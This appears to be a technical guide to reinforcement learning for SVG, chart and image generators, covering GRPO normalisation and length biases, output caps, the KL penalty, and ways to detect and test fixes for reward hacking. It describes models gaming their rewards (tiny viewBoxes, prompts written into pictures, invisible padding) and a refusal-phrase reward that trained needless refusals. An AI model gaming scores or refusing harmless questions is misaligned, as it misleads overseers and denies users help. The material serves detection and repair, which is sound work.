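Dividing by the standard deviation increases a lopsided group's influence, but it still has less than an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, overstates this bias when it says the formula gives the most weight to nearly decided prompts. Its example is a group of eight that splits 7 to 1. If seven rollouts succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 after division, but each success gets only +0.38. The average size is 0.66, compared with 1.00 in an evenly split group. Without division, the averages are 0.22 and 0.50,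 so division raises the lopsided group's influence from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the general rule for large groups. With a success rate of $p$, GRPO gives a small improvement in that rate a weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

while Dr. GRPO gives it a weight of 1 at every $p$. GRPO's weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 7 at 2%. This helps the policy learn from its first successes on a hard prompt, but it helps a rare exploit just as much. If honest drawings always get a no and 2% of rollouts trick the judge into a yes, those rollouts are the successes.

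Dropping the division doesn't remove every bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that only groups with both successes and failures contribute to the update, and that this selection distorts the advantages. GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts and overestimates it on sufficiently easy ones. Continuous image scores rarely tie exactly, so they largely avoid this selection.

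### Short successes and long failures

Liu and colleagues found another bias, in how GRPO averages over tokens. The original formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. If a 400-token drawing and an 800-token drawing both have an advantage of +1, each token in the shorter drawing gets +0.0025 and each token in the longer one gets +0.00125. The optimiser therefore favours short successes even without a length reward.

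The effect is reversed for failures. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 500-token failure gets −0.002, while each token of a 30,000-token loop gets one sixtieth of that. The loop repeats the same choice thousands of times, which offsets some of the dilution, but the token that started the loop receives almost no correction.

Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum response length, stopped this continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter. They also found division by each response's length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

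VERL was one of the five, and both RLRF and *RefineSVG* trained with it. Neither paper's equations divide by length, so it's unclear whether their runs had this bias. The printed objective in CTRL-S divides by both length and standard deviation. Its efficiency reward is meant to curb repetitive code, but the division by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long, repetitive failure.

The equations in RLRF and *RefineSVG* clip the probability ratio of the whole file, so length has a different effect. With RLRF's limit of 1.4, a 1,000-token file reaches the limit once the average token's probability has risen by 0.034%, and a 500-token file reaches it at about 0.067%. Long files would therefore stop contributing to training sooner when the optimiser makes several updates from one batch.

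Dividing by a constant causes a problem for SVG because output lengths vary enormously. A rollout that loops for 30,000 tokens contributes as many equally weighted tokens as sixty 500-token failures. If the optimiser also limits the total size of each update, as RLRF does, one loop can displace much of what the policy would have learned from the other rollouts. Capping the output length prevents this but also changes what the policy learns.

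### Output caps as a hidden length reward

RLRF caps the output length for each batch at the length of that batch's longest reference file plus a small margin. Rodriguez and colleagues introduced the cap to cut loops short and note that it also encourages shorter and cleaner code.

The cap has this effect because a file that reaches it usually lacks a closing tag and fails to render. Suppose a truncated file scores −1, a complete one scores 0.5, and a quarter of the rollouts finish before the cap. Subtracting the mean gives the complete files an advantage of +1.125 and the truncated ones −0.375. Finishing raises the score by 1.5 points, whereas a length reward with a weight of 0.1 can change it by at most 0.2.

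The length cap restricts complex pictures more tightly than simple ones. If the longest reference in a batch has 5,000 tokens and the margin is 200, a picture with a 600-token reference can use more than eight times its reference length, while the most complex picture can exceed its reference by only 4%. The cap therefore does little to prevent bloat in simple drawings, and it penalises slightly verbose code in complex ones, where the policy needs the most room.

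If the cap applied in all of RLRF's ablation runs, it discouraged long files even in the runs without a length reward. But it affects only files longer than the longest reference in the batch, so it can't explain why files shrank to less than half the reference length.

*RefineSVG* has a similar constraint that isn't in its reward formula. Each rollout, including the prompts, images, first draft and corrected file, must fit into 19,024 tokens. The training pictures have references of up to 12,288 tokens. Two files of that length need 24,576 tokens, which was the limit in the preceding fine-tuning stage but is too many for the reinforcement learning stage. When a reference is longer than about 9,500 tokens, the policy has to write at least one of the two files shorter than the reference. This may be one reason the final models' files are so short, but it directly affects only the longest drawings.

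Capping each picture's output at, for example, three times its reference length would treat simple and complex drawings alike and still stop most loops early. The training log should include the share of truncated rollouts, since a high share means the cap is acting as a reward.

### Whether to keep the KL penalty

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's distance from its starting model, and projects differ on whether to use it. RLRF and *RefineSVG* set $\beta$ to zero. GeoSVG-RL uses 0.02 and *SVGFaith* uses 0.04, and CTRL-S and *Back2Struct* also include the penalty. *VFIG* (2026), which converts complex figures to SVG with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, states that the penalty prevents reward hacking and keeps generation stable.

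Rodriguez and colleagues removed the penalty because the reward then rose further instead of levelling off early, and because training no longer had to run the starting model for comparison. They suggest the penalty adds little because SVG syntax and the image rewards already limit what the policy can write. *RefineSVG* argues that the policy has to move far from its starting point to learn how to correct its drafts. In its tests with the 3B model, training was stable with no penalty or a small one, but larger penalties destabilised it.

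A faster-rising reward is weak evidence for removing a penalty that limits reward hacking, because hacking also makes the reward rise faster. RLRF's test of the penalty also lasted only 150 steps, less than a third of the main run. More convincingly, both projects substantially improved SSIM and LPIPS, which were not part of the reward, without the penalty. A run can therefore succeed without it when the reward compares the drawing with a target image.

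The argument about narrow possibilities is much weaker for text-to-SVG, where many different drawings fit the same caption. Yet RLRF also omitted the penalty there, and in that setting the policy wrote prompts into its pictures. Liu and colleagues offer a more useful criterion, which is whether the reward model is learned. A learned model is accurate only on outputs similar to its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy within that range. A rule that checks a mathematical answer is equally accurate on all outputs, so it doesn't need the penalty. CLIP, DreamSim and vision-language judges are learned models, so by this criterion a reward based on them should keep the penalty.

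A small penalty may still fail to stop a cheap exploit. If training could fully optimise the penalised reward, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a tiny viewBox once in 10,000 files. The exploit then becomes more common than honest drawing if it adds more than $\beta \ln 10{,}000$ to the reward, which is 0.37 at $\beta = 0.04$ and 0.18 at 0.02. The one-pixel image could easily add more than that.

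The penalty can be larger for genuine improvement than for the exploit, because it adds up over all the tokens whose probabilities change. The tiny viewBox changes only a few tokens, so the total distance is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, and the penalty at $\beta = 0.04$ is about 0.37. If drawing more accurately requires an average distance of 0.02 per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is 20 and the penalty is 0.8. The penalty is therefore better at preventing broad drift, such as a gradual change in style, than a short trick. This is consistent with what RLRF reports, which is that the penalty slows learning. A designer who keeps the penalty still has to fix known flaws in the scoring code.

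Dividing advantages by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further in groups with similar scores, because the division enlarges the reward differences but not the penalty. In the earlier group of four files that differ only in length, the differences grow by a factor of about 127, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 has the same effect as a $\beta$ of about 0.0003 without the division. GeoSVG-RL and CTRL-S both combine normalised rewards with a penalty, so the penalty's strength varies between groups.

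The clipping threshold and learning rate also limit how far a policy can move. RLRF allows larger changes in each update than *RefineSVG*, GeoSVG-RL and *SVGFaith*, with a clipping threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.2. But its learning rate has a "70% decay every 100 steps". If this means a cut of 70% each time, the last hundred of its 500 steps use less than 1% of the initial rate, so an exploit that first appears late in training has little chance to become common. Someone who trains longer at a constant rate loses this protection and has more reason to keep the KL penalty.

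Another reason to keep it is to preserve the model's other abilities. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their models become increasingly specialised in SVG and may get worse at following general instructions. This matters for an assistant that also has to answer questions about the drawing, but not for a program that only converts images.

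## Detecting reward hacking and checking a fix

A KL penalty can slow an exploit, but somebody still has to notice it. The total reward is a poor place to look, because a successful exploit makes it rise. A more useful routine has five steps, roughly in order of effort:

1. Log each reward term separately, before weights and caps, along with the share of rollouts that render.
2. Track the code length, the canvas size and the types of element in each file.
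3. Look at the highest-scoring rollouts.
4. Score a fixed sample of outputs with a metric that isn't part of the reward.
5. Run the starting model on the same inputs and compare the outputs pair by pair.

Logging takes little enough time to run at every training step. Outside metrics and paired comparisons take longer, so a designer might run them every 50 or 100 steps.

### From symptom to exploit

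A new exploit barely changes the averages at first. Suppose 2% of rollouts use the viewBox `0 0 1 1` and the rest have a canvas 400 units wide. The mean width is then 392 and the median is still 400, but the first percentile (the width that only 1% of files fall below) has dropped from 400 to 1. The log should therefore include low and high percentiles of canvas size and code length.

The table lists common symptoms. Each also has an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a way to tell the two apart.

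| Symptom | Possible exploit | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas size falls | A tiny viewBox lowers the resolution of the comparison | The policy imitates small icons from fine-tuning | Rescore the files at the target's resolution |
| More files contain text elements | The policy writes the prompt into the picture | The prompts ask for labels or logos | Delete the text and rescore |
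| Code shrinks | The length reward outweighs lost detail | The policy stops looping or drops hidden shapes | Compare image scores before and after the code shrank |
| Render rate rises but quality stays flat | A bonus for valid code favours blank or trivial files | The newly valid files belong to harder inputs | Count near-blank images |
| Element count rises but the picture doesn't change | The policy pads the file with invisible elements | The policy builds shapes from smaller parts | Delete random elements and render again |

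Most of these checks change the suspected cause and leave the rest of the file alone. If a file's score drops from 0.8 to 0.1 when the text is deleted, the text accounted for most of the reward.

Sorting rollouts by advantage is a better way to choose which ones to inspect than sorting by raw reward. The highest raw rewards mostly go to easy pictures, whereas the advantage determines what the update reinforces. Sorting also finds rare exploits. If two of the 2,048 rollouts in an RLRF step contain an exploit, a random sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including either. The 20 rollouts with the highest advantages will probably include both if the exploit greatly increases the reward.

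The viewer should display the source code, a full-size rendering and the exact image that the scoring code used. A drawing with a tiny viewBox may look like an ordinary failure at full size, and a reader can understand its high score only by seeing the one-pixel image that was scored.

### Reward per valid sample

If failed code scores zero, a rising render rate increases the average reward even when the drawings don't improve. *CharTide* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the reward by the pass rate, the share of outputs that run.

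Zheng and colleagues train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to write code that reproduces charts. GPT-5 wrote ten questions about each training chart, on features such as titles, legends and trends. During training, a frozen vision-language model called the Inspector answers the questions from the rendered copy, and the share of correct answers is the main reward. A second reward term measures how similar the copy is to the original in the feature space of a pretrained image network. To limit the Inspector's errors, they kept only charts for which a Qwen model, shown the original, could answer at least nine of the ten questions.

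Suppose the pass rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during training and the mean reward rises from 0.42 to 0.63. The reward has grown by half, but so has the pass rate:

$$\frac{0.42}{0.6} = 0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.63}{0.9} = 0.70$$

The policy writes more code that runs, but the charts from that code score no better on average than before. Working code is a real improvement, so this isn't necessarily hacking.

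A flat ratio can also hide progress, because the newly valid samples may be harder. In this example, the charts that already ran might have improved from 0.70 to 0.75, while the new ones, which make up a third of all running charts, score 0.60. The average would still be 0.70. Comparing only inputs that produced running code both before and after training would show the improvement.

In CharTide's training curves, both reward terms kept rising even when divided by the pass rate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this "strongly refutes" reward hacking, but it shows only that a higher pass rate can't explain the whole increase. The check still uses the training reward, so any exploit that raises the score of a valid file also raises the ratio. RLRF's tiny viewBox exploit would pass this check because those files render. A chart policy could also print each bar's value next to it, so that the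 Inspector can read the answer without judging the bar's height. Zheng and colleagues don't report this exploit, but their check wouldn't detect it.

Their benchmark results are better evidence. On ChartMimic, failed scripts count as zero, so dividing the published scores by the share of scripts that ran gives the average per running chart:

| Model | Scripts that ran | Element score per running chart | GPT-4o's visual score per running chart |
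|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| 7B after | 96.7% | 84.5 | 94.7 |
| 8B before | 93.7% | 86.3 | 95.4 |
| 8B after | 97.3% | 85.3 | 95.3 |

Counting only scripts that ran, the 7B model's charts improved in GPT-4o's judgement but hardly changed in text, layout, chart types and colours. The 8B model's entire gain on this benchmark came from more scripts running. On another benchmark, Plot2Code, its text-match score for scripts that ran rose from 67 to 70. These results don't suggest hacking, but the charts themselves improved less than the training curves imply.

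Averaging scores only over charts whose code runs can give a high score to a model that crashes on every difficult chart. Plot2Code originally computed its scores this way, and Zheng and colleagues changed it to count failures as zero. A training log should contain the pass rate, the average score over all rollouts and the average score over valid ones.

The shape of a reward curve doesn't show conclusively whether a model is reward hacking either. Visual-ERM's comparison treats an early plateau as a sign of hacking, while CharTide treats a steady rise as evidence against it.

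### Outside metrics that miss the fault

An outside metric is useful only if it responds to the fault in question. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates pixel images, on four rewards and tracked eight metrics during each run. The rewards were HPS (which predicts human preference), an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the object detector.

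All four rewards led to some form of hacking. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for requested objects and prompt consistency. The images became oversaturated, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector or the prompt-matching model produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave more balanced results, but the colours were still unrealistic. Every run also produced malformed objects, including distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

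To test whether existing reward models detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image free of visible faults and one faulty image for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The best existing model, ImageReward, had an accuracy of 68%, counting ties as half correct. Any of these metrics could therefore have stayed level while malformed objects became more common in the images.

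Hong and colleagues then built their own artifact detector, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of this question by repeatedly rewriting it in response to images the model had misclassified, using only about 200 labelled images. The detector was 80% accurate on the pairs, but this figure is meaningful only if the pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question.

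They also added the detector to each reward and retrained. These are the 7B model's scores from GPT-4o on WISE, a text-to-image benchmark:

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and artifact detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Object detector and artifact detector | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

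Training with HPS as the only reward made the images less realistic than the starting model's. Adding the artifact detector raised realism well above the starting level but removed most of the gain in aesthetics. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. These results are more convincing than a rise in the artifact detector's own score would be, because GPT-4o judged the images and wasn't part of any reward.

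The 1B model's results are less clear. Every reward raised all three GPT-4o scores above the starting model's, even without the artifact detector. Training with the object detector reward lowered the specialised aesthetic metric, but GPT-4o still rated the images as more attractive than the starting model's. For this model, the falling metric shows that the reward had a bias, but it doesn't show that training made the images worse overall.

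The same method could work for SVG with about 200 labelled drawings. The labels would have to cover faults specific to drawings, such as stray shapes or gaps in outlines, rather than a lack of photographic realism, which isn't a fault in a flat cartoon.

### Proxy reward and true outcome

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues formally separate the proxy reward from the true outcome, which is whether the response solves the task. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and estimated the outcome with a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. In the main experiments, they used this judge only for evaluation.

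The main task pairs a picture with a question. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest reward checks only for refusal phrases. On dangerous questions, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On harmless questions, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal loses 1.5. If the model thinks a question has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, refusing pays more whenever

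$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

which means whenever $p$ exceeds one third. The reward therefore encourages the model to refuse many questions that it considers probably harmless.

With the 2B model, this reward rose throughout training while response quality fell. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge rated the responses 0.98 points lower on average than the starting model's. It classified 42.6% of them as hacks, a category that includes needless refusals and stock answers.

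A second reward also measured how many words of a reference answer appeared in the response. The hacking rate fell to 25.5%, and average quality rose to 0.21 points above the starting model's, but 40% of the responses were worse than the starting model's. With the 32B model, the average gain was 0.22 points and 26.4% of responses were worse. A comparison with the starting model should therefore report the share of outputs that got worse as well as the average change.

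Yao and colleagues also calculate a "newly rewarded failure rate", the share of hacks among responses that earn a higher proxy reward than the starting model's response. In several runs, this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so responses whose reward had increased were more likely to be hacks than responses in general. They take this as confirmation that reinforcement learning creates new failures.

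That conclusion goes too far, because the measure doesn't account for whether the starting model had already failed on the same inputs. Suppose the reward rises on 50 of 100 inputs, and 25 of those 50 responses (50%) are hacks, compared with 40 of all 100 (40%). If the starting model had already failed on 20 of those 25 inputs, training created only five new failures in that group. For SVG, a more direct measure is the number of inputs that the starting model drew acceptably but the trained model didn't.

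The judge and the policy are both Qwen models, as in RLRF's text-to-SVG test, so they may miss some of the same errors. Human ratings of a random sample would help estimate how often the judge is wrong.

A judge that applies the same criteria as the reward can also be too similar to it to detect hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on medical and scientific tasks with rubrics, which list criteria that a good response should meet. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the starting model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. At least one judge of an SVG run should therefore compare the old and new drawings without seeing the training criteria.

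### Faults in one image and drift between two

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built separate detectors for faults visible in a single picture and faults that appear only when a picture is compared with an earlier one.

In their main experiments, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model that generates pixel images. The reward combined a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes with checklists of what each picture should and shouldn't contain. They examined 205 failures of their best model from the first stage and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

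A vision-language model can detect garbled text from a single image. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge that way, so its detector compares the image with one that the frozen starting model produced for the same prompt. It judges each pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second image. Each detector runs only on prompts where the behaviour would be a fault, so a request for a photograph doesn't trigger the photorealism check.

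The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. With $z$ for the standardised preference reward and $v$ equal to 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the adjusted reward is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Detecting an exploit sets a positive preference reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. Suppose three images have preference rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the first is flagged for drifting towards photorealism. Without the flag, subtracting the mean would give advantages of +1, 0 and −1. Setting the first reward to zero makes the mean zero, so the advantages become 0, 0.5 and −0.5. This term then neither reinforces nor discourages the drifted image.

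With the veto, an image earns nothing extra for passing the detectors, so the policy can't raise its reward by optimizing for them. Ban and colleagues also tested adding the detector results to the reward. Gemini-3.5-flash preferred the model trained this way to the starting model in 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with the veto. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%.

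The detectors didn't improve the overall win rate. The first-stage model, trained without them, had a win rate of 64.2%, slightly above the 63.5% of the second model, trained with the veto. Clean text accounted for 9% of the second model's wins and 3% of the first's, which suggests the text detector had some effect. Averaging the two models' weights raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind votes on the public Arena leaderboard, this combined model scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the starting model. The preference model was trained on votes from the same platform, but fooling it wouldn't by itself win votes from people.

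For SVG, checking images one at a time would work for finding blank pages and unrequested captions. A gradual loss of detail is easier to see by comparing an image with one drawn by the starting model, especially in text-to-SVG, where there is no target picture.

### Testing a repair

Before retraining, a designer can rescore saved examples of the exploit with the repaired reward. If a caption-only file still scores higher than genuine drawings of the same prompt, the repair has failed. A repair that passes this test can still fail during training if the policy finds a variation of the exploit that isn't among the saved examples.

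The repaired reward then needs several training runs with different random seeds. In the LeetCode experiment, hacking took over in two of three runs screened with the Haiku judge. If the true rate is two thirds, a single run with an ineffective repair will be clean a third of the time, but three runs will all be clean only about 4% of the time. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, it takes eight runs to bring the chance that all are clean below 5%. The unrepaired reward should run with the same seeds and number of steps, and the comparison should use the last checkpoint of each run, not the best.

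This takes a lot of compute when the exploit is rare. A test that needs less is to start from a checkpoint that already uses the exploit and train it on the repaired reward. The exploit should become less common over time. If it persists, the repair may have stopped rewarding the exploit without penalizing it, as stripping captions does.

A repair can introduce a new weakness, so checking for new exploits means repeating the whole detection routine. Yao and colleagues tried to improve their second reward by giving points for naming objects visible in the image and deducting points for words that matched neither the image nor the reference answer. A response can earn those points by listing objects without using them in its reasoning. The hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% in the 2B model and also increased at the three larger sizes. The 2B increase is only about seven responses on the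 320 test questions, so the rise across all four models is more persuasive than the size of any one increase.

When a vision-language model checked the visual evidence instead, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra visual information helps only if the verifier is reliable. But this test used questions about charts instead of the safety task, and the same model checked the evidence during training and judged the evaluation. The result may therefore reflect the change of task or the judge's agreement with itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stronger verifiers greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

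The last part of the test is to check how the fix affects legitimate output. The designer can collect good files that resemble the exploit, such as logos with text, compact icons and drawings with very short code, and count how many the new rule rejects or marks down. More false alarms are acceptable when the rule is used for screening than when it applies a penalty, because a mistaken penalty does more harm.

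For example, one of Ban and colleagues' checklists penalises unrequested additions to an image. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed unwanted decoration but also reduced a harmless background to flat white. Restricting it to prompts that call for strict adherence raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. They checked the classifier that identifies these prompts against their own labels for 400 prompts. It wrongly marked 20 of the 278 more flexible prompts as strict, so images for about 7% of those prompts would still lose legitimate detail.

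A model's average score can stay the same while it improves on many prompts and gets worse on many others. On 1,000 test prompts, Ban and colleagues' model trained without exploit detectors clearly lost to the starting model on 204, and the model trained with them clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were losses for both, so the model with detectors avoided 112 of the other model's losses but had 142 new ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each result comes from a single seed. Training the same recipe twice with different seeds would show how many prompts change outcome by chance.
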